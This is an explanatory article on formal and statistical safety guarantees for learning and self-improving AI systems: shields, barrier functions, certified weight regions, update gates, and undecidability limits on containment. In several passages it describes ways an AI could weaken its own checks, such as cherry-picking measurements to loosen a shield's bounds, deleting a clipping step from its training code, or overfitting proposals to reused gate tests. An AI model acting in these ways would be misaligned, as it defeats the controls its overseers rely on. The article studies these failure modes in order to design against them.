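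The extra freedom varies a lot with the limit. On a simulated drone-delivery task, a policy that pursued reward without regard to safety reached a bad state in 24% of runs. With a limit of 20%, the shield built from logs held that rate to 20.0% and allowed 65.6% of the proposed actions. It allowed 25.9% of them with a limit of 5%, and 20.7% with a zero threshold.

The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gets the missing information from the policy. Each state has a "safety level", the highest probability of later harm still permitted, which starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, the policy must also output a safety level for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these levels may not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in its state.

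In the server room, a slight cut taken at a level of 1% has a 0.1% chance of overheating the room, and an overheated room has a level of 100%. That leaves a level of about 0.9% if the room doesn't overheat. In the weather example, the policy has to assign its allowance to humid or to dry afternoons before the weather is known. The resulting guarantee covers the whole run, during training and afterwards, and the policy earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

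### Slowing the approach to the limit

For systems that change gradually, such as a temperature or a robot's position, control engineers often use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary of its safe region. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind.

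The engineer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is at least 0 only where the state is safe. In the version for systems that act in steps, which Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use for a mobile robot, an action is permissible only if

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

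This $\gamma$ sets how fast the margin may shrink and has nothing to do with the discount factor in the reward.

For the server room, the margin is $h = 27 - T$, where $T$ is the air temperature in °C. At 25 °C, $h = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the next margin must be at least $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, so the next temperature may be at most 25.5 °C. If the room reaches the maximum at each step, the next two maximums are 25.875 °C and about 26.16 °C. After $k$ steps the maximum is $27 - 2 \times 0.75^k$, which approaches 27 but never reaches it.

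The proof is a short induction. If $h$ starts at or above 0 and each step keeps at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of it, then after $k$ steps $h$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) includes the same argument and adds that if the condition also holds outside the safe region, it draws the system back. At 28 °C, where $h = -1$, the next temperature could be at most 27.75 °C. A larger $\gamma$ makes the rule more permissive. From 25 °C, the room could reach 27 °C in a single step with $\gamma = 1$, but only 25.1 °C with $\gamma = 0.05$.

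A barrier function can correct an action as well as reject it. Suppose the policy sets the fans to 40% and the model predicts 25.8 °C, while 50% would give exactly 25.5 °C. The filter sends 50%, the permissible command closest to the original. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with filters that switch to a backup controller only when the system reaches the edge of the safe region. Switching restricts the policy less, but it can make the equipment jerk back and forth if the policy keeps driving the system toward the edge.

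All this assumes that a permissible action always exists, and the formula $27 - T$ doesn't ensure that. Suppose a surge can heat the room by 1 °C in one step even with all the cooling at full power. At 26.8 °C the rule requires the next temperature to be at most 26.85 °C, which no command can achieve during such a surge. So $27 - T$ is not a valid barrier function for that room. A valid one must account for heat that is already on its way. Wang and colleagues give the similar example of a car on a race track, which must stay further from the edge the faster it goes because it needs more room to stop or turn.

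Most of the work is therefore in finding a valid function, and Wang and colleagues say there is no universal formula for one. If the system has only a few variables, a computer can divide the possible states into a grid and calculate the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe. This becomes impractical with many variables, so engineers use neural networks to approximate the function. A network that satisfies the condition nearly everywhere may work well, but it doesn't prove the system is safe until someone shows that it satisfies the condition everywhere that matters.

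Another limitation is that the inequality covers only the five-minute readings, so the air could exceed 27 °C between them and come back down. Wang and colleagues warn that real systems need a separate argument for those intervals.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues show that the method can run on modest hardware. Their robot used laser readings to compute an obstacle-free region ten times a second, and the barrier conditions kept every corner of the robot inside it. The guarantee applies only to the region that the laser found to be free, so it does not cover obstacles that the laser missed.

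### Why the guarantee survives an update

The proof that a shield is safe does not refer to the policy's weights. Heck and colleagues count a shield as safe only if it makes every possible policy safe, including policies that act at random or depend on the full history. The barrier proof also does not depend on how an action was chosen, because it requires only that each executed action satisfy the inequality. Both proofs therefore still apply after the policy is retrained, and nobody has to check the new weights, as they would if safety depended on a certified region.

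This makes shields unusually well suited to systems that keep learning. A bad update may force the shield to override almost every command and raise the electricity bill, but the limit still holds. The exceptions are updates that alter the shield itself or change what a command means, as with the redefined fan command earlier.

The proof's first assumption is that the model is correct. If a deep cut carries a 2% risk but the model estimates 0.5%, a shield with a 1% threshold allows the cut every time. The theorem is still true of the modeled room, but it doesn't apply to the real one.

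The basic theorems also assume that the shield receives the full state. If the hottest rack has no sensor, the shield can approve an action that overheats it, even if every temperature reading is accurate.

The specification can also be incomplete. A controller could keep its own room at 26 °C by drawing chilled water away from the room next door. If the specification covers only the first room, the shield won't block this. A better model wouldn't help, because even a perfect prediction of the second room's temperature has no effect unless the specification covers that room too.

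### When engineers know only part of the model

Engineers can relax the first of these assumptions by letting the shield learn too. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), Feng, Zhu and colleagues take the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. If the model is exact, a simple shield allows the train to accelerate at rate $A$ for the next $T$ seconds only if

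$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

where $x$ is its position, $v$ its speed and $B$ its braking rate. The left-hand side is the place where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for $T$ seconds and then braked as hard as it could.

In the adaptive version, a command $u$ produces an acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where neither $\theta$ nor $\varphi$ is known exactly. The shield keeps bounds on both and calculates the stopping distance from the weakest braking those bounds allow. If the bounds at first guarantee only 0.5 m/s² of braking, the shield must allow 400 metres for a train moving at 20 m/s to stop. If measurements later show that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s², that distance falls to 250 metres, and the train may keep its speed for longer. The proof covers every value of the bounds, so nobody has to prove anything again while the train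 is running.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a total allowance for error, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses up some of it. When the allowance runs out, the bounds stop changing but still apply. The main theorem is that any agent, whether or not it learns, stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the allowance, if it starts in a safe state with correct bounds.

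In this design, the learner may help decide which measurements to combine, but it has to do so without knowing their values, and it can't reuse a measurement in a later step. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times, keep only the most favorable results, and obtain a bound that allows it to go faster than is safe. A system trained with reinforcement learning could learn to do this without anyone intending it, since looser restrictions usually mean more reward.

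The theorem applies only to what Feng and colleagues call compatible environments, where the real train fits the form of the model and the measurement noise follows the stated distribution. Engineers still have to get that form right, because the shield can learn only the numbers in the model. If the brakes faded at high speed, for example, no values of $\theta$ and $\varphi$ would describe the train.

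Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2026 robust shields need less insight into the form. They estimate each transition probability from samples, put a confidence interval around it, and use the worst probabilities the intervals allow in their calculations. As in the 2025 version, the shield carries an allowance for harm from one step to the next. The guarantee for the whole run holds if every interval contains the true value, which the method ensures with a stated confidence (95% in the experiments).

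The intervals make the shield more cautious when there is less data. If engineers try slight cuts 100 times and the room never overheats, the 95% interval for the risk still extends to 3.6%. A shield with a 1% threshold has to block the cut even if its true risk is 0.1%. Bringing the upper end below 1% would take 368 trials without overheating. In practice it would take more, because a full model has many probabilities and the 5% chance of error has to be divided among them.

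Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. Their shields met the required safety level in every test where they could be used, but in one Pacman variant with few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the number of samples increased, rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge. Shields that used the best single estimate of each probability often earned more at first but frequently fell short of the required safety with small or moderate samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the measurements.

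The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. In a real server room, the most dangerous commands can't safely be tried hundreds of times, and if the samples come from a simulator instead, the guarantee applies to the simulator. Sampling also can't show that an outcome never happens, so the method requires either a list of the possible outcomes or an assumption that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, the method could miss a failure rarer than the minimum.

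### Can the pattern extend to general AI?

A shield combines a model of the surroundings, a statement of what is acceptable and a calculation that connects them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same combination for AI in general, including systems much more capable than today's. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate, who also worked on the robust shields.

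The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about those effects. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, the proposal allows an estimate that approaches a true bound with more computation.

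Much of the argument for such proofs is about why tests alone are not enough. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model that no practical test would find. Past results may also become less reliable as conditions change. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, a million safe miles are weaker evidence about the next million. Advocates of proofs point to bridges for comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. But bridge engineers had a physical theory of loads and materials, and critics dispute whether anything similar is available for general AI.

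Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs work on complete sets of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Dickson adds that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Engineers have known about such limits for decades.

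In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a system that had to prove an action harmless to people would need a model of the human body, yet scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but rejects the idea that this could replace other AI safety work, partly because developers who built only such tools would lose out to those who built general systems.

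Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. They concede that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally and suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions that suit a particular setting. Their world model needs to describe only the effects that matter to the specification, and it can overestimate the danger where it is uncertain. Supporters of the approach also expect AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. That would help with the verifier, but less with the world model and the specification, which are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge about the world and about what people want.

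Exaggerating the danger is the most promising of these replies, and it works well in the server room. Engineers who don't know exactly how fast a surge heats the air can assume the worst plausible rate and lose a few euros. The same step is far more restrictive for an AI system that gives people advice, because whether a paragraph of chemistry does harm depends on who reads it. If engineers assume the worst possible reader, almost any useful paragraph could lead to harm, and the verifier has to reject it, much as a zero-threshold shield bans both cooling cuts. If they assume a less dangerous reader, the guarantee depends on a theory of human behaviour that nobody has.

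The critics have the stronger argument so far about open-ended tasks. But their objection depends much more on how many ways a system can affect the world than on how capable or changeable the system is. A very general AI could run the server room and rewrite itself every night, and a shield's theorem would cover it as well as it covers a small neural network, as long as the AI could affect the room only through commands that the shield checks.

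## Proofs that hold by restricting how the system may change

A shield needs a point that every action passes through and a model of what each action can lead to. Engineers who have neither, or who want a policy that is safe without a separate component to overrule it, can restrict the system's updates instead of its actions. They can prove in advance that a whole range of weights is safe and keep every update inside that range, or they can let the system propose any change and test each proposal before it takes effect.

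### Proving that a range of weights is safe

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$. In one state of the server room its input is 2, and it picks the safe action whenever the margin $2w$ is positive. Training has left the weight at 0.5, so the margin is 1. If the engineers allow any weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the margin can range from 0.2 to 1.8. It is always positive, so the network picks the safe action at every permitted weight, and nobody has to test the weights one by one. If a later update would set $w$ to −0.2, the margin would be −0.4 and the network would pick the unsafe action. The training algorithm therefore moves the weight to the nearest permitted value, 0.1, and continues from there.

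This calculation is a small example of interval bound propagation. In a larger network, every weight has its own range, and the ranges together form a box. The algorithm works out the lowest and highest value that each sum in the first layer can take, applies the layer's nonlinear function to both, and passes the resulting ranges to the next layer. (The function must never decrease, which is true of most common ones.) At the output, it compares the lowest possible score of the safe action with the highest possible score of each unsafe one. If the safe action's score is higher every time, the proof covers every combination of weights in the box. According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

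The bounds can be wider than the true range of scores, but never narrower. Suppose the value $2w$ feeds a second layer, which multiplies it by three to score the safe action and leaves it unchanged to score the unsafe action. The safe action wins for every positive $w$. But when $w$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the safe score runs from 0.6 to 5.4 and the unsafe score from 0.2 to 1.8. The algorithm compares the lowest safe score, 0.6, with the highest unsafe score, 1.8, and the proof fails. Those two scores can never occur together, since one needs $w = 0.1$ and the other $w = 0.9$, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both scores depend on the same $w$. For ranges centered on 0.5, the algorithm can certify only weights strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. The bounds become looser in deeper networks.

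Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weights that contains the current weights and in which every network meets the specification. A region containing only the current weights would qualify but would not let the network learn, so the aim is to find the largest such region. The search widens the ranges of allowed weights and uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained reinforcement learning, to penalise any widening that might break the specification. A final check certifies the result.

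If the specification concerns an average over future inputs, such as accuracy, the certificate also needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the worst accuracy in the region must exceed the required level by 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

The largest region is not always the most useful, because the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and leave the most important ones almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to recognise two handwritten digits, then had it learn two more without leaving its region. It reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair. The researchers then used sample data from the new task to find the weights it would need, held 82.5% of the weights fixed and widened the ranges of the rest. Accuracy rose to 73%, although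 it varied a lot between runs. Without data from the new task, the best average was 39%. A certified region therefore works much better when engineers know roughly what the system will have to learn next, but they often hope an adaptive system will spare them from having to predict this.

The usual informal alternative is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a training penalty for changing weights that mattered to an earlier task. On a series of five tasks involving digits, training inside certified regions gave average accuracy broadly similar to that of this and other informal methods, and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. On a photo benchmark, the guaranteed minimum was sometimes well below the accuracy the informal methods achieved. Learning two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds with certification and 15 seconds with elastic weight consolidation.

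For the photos and for a set of text-classification tasks, only the last part of the network could change. The text experiments trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, first to detect hate speech in one dataset and then in others. The earlier layers were kept fixed because the bounds are loose. Uncertainty in an early layer widens the ranges in every later one, so in a deep network the search may not allow the early layers to change at all. None of these experiments certified a region for all the weights of a large model.

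### Keeping reinforcement learning inside the region

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to policies. The method needs a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. Engineers can often write such a rule without a full model of the surroundings, for example "never switch off a second chiller when the room is above 26 °C". The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions in that state.

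The region has to guarantee that the policy's top-scoring action is safe in each listed state. "Top-scoring" is awkward to optimise because it jumps from one action to another, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions, it is enough for that total to exceed

$$\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

If the $M$ safe actions in a state have a combined probability above $M/(M+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the combined probability must exceed two thirds. SafeAdapt uses interval bound propagation to find a range for each weight such that the condition holds in every listed state while all the weights stay within their ranges. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on a new task, and SafeAdapt clips any weight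 that has left its range after each update. Every resulting policy is provably safe on the original task if it always takes its most probable action. The proof doesn't depend on the new task's reward or data, so the guarantee holds even if the reward is badly chosen.

The main test used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. Each policy first learned to cross one 4×4 map safely, then trained on another map with the holes in different places. The researchers then checked how it would behave on the first map. The results are averages over ten training runs.

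| Training on the new map | Old map: dangerous squares where the policy acts safely | Old map: safe crossings | New map: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Elastic weight consolidation helped, but it relies on a penalty that a strong enough reward can outweigh, while SafeAdapt sets a hard boundary that no reward can push a weight past. On an 8×8 map, SafeAdapt still acted safely in every dangerous square of the old map, compared with 79% for elastic weight consolidation. However, the protection began to reduce performance on the new map, where SafeAdapt reached the goal in 88% of runs and the other methods reached it every time.

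In a second game, about collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, agents trained with all three methods followed safe paths when returned to the old layout. But agents trained with the two uncertified methods no longer chose the safe action in about 7% of dangerous states. Their paths didn't cross those states, so a test based only on watching them play would have missed the problem.

The guarantee covers only the old map, so the agent can fall into the new map's holes any number of times while it trains there. In the server room, a controller that adapted to a new arrangement of racks would still be safe if the old arrangement came back. To protect both, engineers would need a policy that is already safe in the new arrangement, a region of safe weights around it, and updates that stay where the two regions overlap. If one region allows weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other from 0.6 to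 1.0, only 0.6 to 0.9 remains, and further arrangements can narrow that range but not widen it.

The guarantee also depends on the policy always taking its top action. A policy can meet the two-thirds condition and still give almost a third of its probability to unsafe actions, so a policy that explores by sampling its actions would sometimes take unsafe ones. The algorithm also has to cover every dangerous state, and each of those states must have a safe action. That is easy on a grid of 64 squares, but ten temperature sensors with 20 possible readings each have about 10 trillion combinations. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states and longer series of tasks to future work.

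### Testing each update

Testing avoids most of this, because a test needs no access to the weights. An influential version is the Seldonian algorithm, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of error $\delta$. If the algorithm $a$ turns data $D$ into a policy $a(D)$, it must satisfy

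$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability reflects randomness in the data sample. An unrepresentative sample can lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy, but in at most a fraction $\delta$ of cases. The algorithm uses standard statistical tests to bound $g$ and keeps the existing policy if the evidence is too weak.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes, where $g$ was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. A conventional learning algorithm often recommended treatments that made such episodes more common, even though its reward penalised them. The Seldonian algorithm never recommended such a treatment in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.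 *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model trained by another algorithm. An update gate removes that restriction by applying the test to proposals from any source.

The number of tests depends on how rare a failure must be and how many updates the gate has to judge. Suppose an update may enter the server room only if it causes overheating in fewer than 0.1% of cases. By the same arithmetic as for any clean run of trials, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show this for one update at 95% confidence. But a controller that changes every night makes about 100 proposals by spring, and if all of them were slightly too dangerous, a gate with a 5% error rate would pass about five. To keep the chance of passing even one below 5%, the engineers can divide the 5% equally, which leaves 0.05% for each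 update. The number of tests $n$ must then satisfy $0.999^n \le 0.0005$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.999} \approx 7{,}600.$$

Making the standard 100 times stricter requires only about 2.5 times as many tests, because the number of tests grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. Even so, 100 updates require 760,000 tests in total.

The stricter gate also rejects more good updates. An update that overheats the room in only 0.01% of cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, but only a 47% chance of getting through 7,600. Engineers could reject fewer good updates by allowing a few failures and running more tests to compensate.

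### One allowance for every update

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this bookkeeping in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their gate replaces the Gödel machine's formal proof with a statistical test that a new version scores higher than the current one. If test $k$ passes a non-improving update with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and the $\alpha_k$ add up to at most $\delta$, then the probability of ever accepting such an update is at most $\delta$. The proof adds up the separate chances of error, so it doesn't require the updates to be independent. Later proposals may build on earlier ones, but each test must remain valid given everything that came before it.

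The number of updates doesn't have to be known in advance. With $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, the allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the system runs. Each update needs more tests than the one before, though. For the 0.1% overheating limit, the first update would need about 3,700 failure-free tests and the hundredth about 12,200.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences in which a system adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. A quick screen of eight comparisons per proposal accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of the sequences. The gate accepted no such changes and finished with slightly better settings, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that applied a new 5% error allowance to each update also made no errors and used fewer evaluations than the full gate. The shared allowance gave a guarantee for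 the whole sequence but no measurable benefit in this experiment.

They also tested the gate on real training of an image classifier, using 25,000 paired comparisons per decision. The gate accepted the first update, which improved accuracy by 11.9 points. The second update had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the fresh comparisons, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works on a real network but give little evidence about its long-run error rate.

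### Certificates that allow early stopping

An anytime-valid test remains correct however often testers check the results, so they can stop as soon as the result is clear. Stopping an ordinary test at the first good-looking result is a mistake, because each check is another opportunity for such a result to appear by chance.

A simple version works like a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and runs the old and new versions on each case. If $X$ is the new score minus the old, between −1 and 1, the tester multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda X$, where $\lambda$ is a fraction chosen before seeing the result. When the update is no improvement, the stake cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each win with $X = 1$ multiplies the stake by 1.5. Accepting the update at an error rate of 5% requires a stake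 of 20, which takes eight such wins in a row. An error rate of 0.05% requires a stake of 2,000, which takes 19.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built such tests into a coding agent. The language model stays frozen, but the agent may adjust a small component that chooses among written strategy hints, and it may edit the surrounding software, including its prompts and step limits. For each proposed edit to that software, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the improvement. It accepts the edit only if the bound exceeds a threshold, and it records the decision and the error allowance used in a certificate that people can audit.

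The experiments provide almost no evidence of how well this gate works. In its own run on 52 software repair tasks, the gate accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run and 29 in a control run, even though both used the same configuration, so a difference of seven tasks can be due to chance. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because one round of it took about 90 minutes, while the other components together took about 7 minutes. The full system's reported gain of five tasks over the control is therefore not evidence for the gate. That gain is also smaller than the difference between the two runs with identical configurations.

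Gates that accept almost nothing may be common when test cases are scarce. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows. They paired two language models with three question-answering and coding benchmarks, and ran each of the six combinations five times, for 30 rounds each time. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

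| Rule for accepting an update | Improving proposals accepted | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Final gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher test score | 51% | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| A separate statistical test for each update | 8% | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Wu and colleagues' gate, one version | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST | 14% | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The version of Wu and colleagues' gate in the table accepted three updates across all runs, and another version accepted none. Each experiment had only 200 test cases. If engineers divide a 5% chance of error evenly over 30 updates, a basic test on 200 cases requires an observed gain of more than 25 points from each update, which few updates achieve.

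TRUST accepts more updates because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, but does not rule out every one. In these experiments, the limit was 30%, and an update was unacceptably bad if it lost at least 10 points. The measured results were far better than the guarantee required. But a long run of updates that each lost nine points would not violate the guarantee. Researchers who study medical software call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep.

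A bound on the share of bad updates may be sensible when an agent's score can recover later. It suits a safety limit much less, because one bad update could destroy a rack of servers. All the gates in the table were based on average task scores, and an agent can improve its average while becoming more likely to do something forbidden. A gate that enforces a limit has to count violations, so the arithmetic for rare failures applies.

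### When the tests stop matching the system's use

All these guarantees apply only to the mix of cases that the tests represent. Suppose an updated controller overheats the room on one extremely hot afternoon in 20 and never otherwise. If such afternoons make up 1% of the test cases, its failure rate is 0.05%, which meets the 0.1% limit. In a summer when 30% of afternoons are that hot, the rate is 1.5%. The gate's statistics were correct, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

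The system can also cause the mismatch. If a controller cools more cheaply at night, operators may move more computing jobs to the night, creating a heat load the tests never included. Sengupta's gate subtracts a correction that grows with how far an edit shifts the distribution of rewards. The correction depends on a constant that engineers have to assume, because no method gives a guaranteed estimate of it during operation. The statistical tools come from published theorems, but Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture that they still guarantee safety when the agent shapes its own data.

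Reusing test cases causes a subtler problem. An agent that sees which proposals passed gradually fits its later proposals to those cases, so they can pass without being improvements. TRUST therefore requires more evidence from cases it has used before. In one set of runs, 23.3% of accepted updates were not improvements when this correction was absent, and the share fell to zero with a strong correction. The theorem assumes that the correction is strong enough, but Gao and colleagues concede that they can't determine the right strength from data. Fresh cases remove the need to guess it, if engineers can keep producing them and the agent can't influence which ones they choose.

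### What each approach costs

A certified region requires more knowledge at the start than a gate does. Somebody has to specify which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and the network has to be simple enough for the bounds to be useful. After that, each update only requires clipping the weights, which takes very little time, and the same proof covers any number of updates, including ones an attacker designed. A gate can work without access to the system's internals, but it needs new evidence for each update.

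Clipping also limits learning because it stops an update at the edge of the box, even if the weights just beyond it are safe. This happens in the one-weight example, where every positive weight is safe. A gate can accept a complete redesign, but it may reject most improvements.

Gates are the only one of these methods that researchers have applied to an entire large language model agent, but ruling out rare failures with them takes many tests. If an update may fail at most once in a million uses, each of 100 updates needs about 7.6 million tests without a failure. A region avoids this problem because its proof covers every listed state, however rarely it occurs, but so far the method works only for small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

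Engineers could combine the two for a small controller. Nightly updates would stay inside a certified region, and larger changes would go through a gate. After a larger change, the engineers would compute a new region around the new weights. This would avoid most of the testing, though each new region would also need its own proof.

Each of these arrangements needs a part that updates can't change. Wu and colleagues require the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the allowed error has been used to be outside what the system may modify. SafeAdapt depends on a clipping step in the training program and on the list of unsafe actions. A controller that changes only its weights can't change either, but an agent with permission to edit its own training code could delete the clipping step.

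## What has been proved impossible

An agent that may edit its own code can propose any program as its next version. No gate that screens these proposals can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it could ever break a limit. Related theorems limit what a self-improving system can prove about its successors, what it can learn from finite data, and how many updates a statistical gate can safely accept. All of these results rest on assumptions, and engineers can often build a system that does not meet one of them.

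### No checker can judge every program

No program can solve Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop when run on that input. Suppose a program D could always do this correctly. Then someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to determine whether that program stops when given its own code. If D outputs yes, G loops forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct.

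*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program does harm. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T in isolation and, if T stops, switches off every chiller in the server room. The second program does harm exactly when T stops, so a checker that could always detect harm would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

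The proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time. It rules out only a checker that always finishes, never abstains and never makes a mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for a rule of the form "never do this", a gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program and watching, but no procedure can eventually clear every safe program. One of the paper's examples is a program that checks even numbers in turn and does the forbidden thing if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$,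 but they haven't proved the conjecture. For a duty such as "answer every request eventually", a gatekeeper can't reliably confirm violations either, because an answer that hasn't come yet may still come.

A time limit of $T$ steps makes the question answerable, because a gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps in a sealed environment. But Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code, breaks the safety limit if the result is "safe", and does nothing if the result is "unsafe". Any gatekeeper that finishes early enough is wrong about this program. In a test of eight gatekeepers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the seven faster ones were wrong at every time limit about the programs written to defeat them, and only the one that ran the program for the full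 time was right.

Real computers have finite memory, which also makes the question answerable in principle. A program that uses $m$ bits has at most $2^m$ states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated one. But with only 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Such cases seem to be rare unless somebody looks for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose behaviour the available methods couldn't determine. Only 1.6% of the rest were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Random programs are a poor guide to self-improvement, though, because an agent rewarded for getting updates past a gate is searching for programs that pass, and some of those may pass because they exploit what the gate fails to check.

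### Building only what a checker can handle

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but they propose building systems from components already proved to have a desired property. If combining the components preserves that property, designers can build endlessly many systems that have it. The proposal also requires every system to finish its computation in a finite number of steps.

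Ordinary feed-forward networks already do this, because each output takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions. If the input has $L$ bits, somebody could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking whether a feed-forward network meets an alignment property on every input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on the worst cases as networks grow. The same result shows that this check is impossible in general for systems that can run any program.

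Melo and colleagues also suggest the less demanding approach of running a judging function on every output and replacing any that fails with a harmless default. This is effectively a shield, and people still have to write the judging function.

Engineers already use checkers that reject whatever they can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle's examples include the verifier for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, and proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a machine can check. Any such checker also rejects some safe programs. One is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and breaks the limit if it finds one. A sound checker never certifies this program, so the program never breaks the limit. Rejecting it is no loss, but the theorem doesn't establish how much useful code a cautious checker also rejects.

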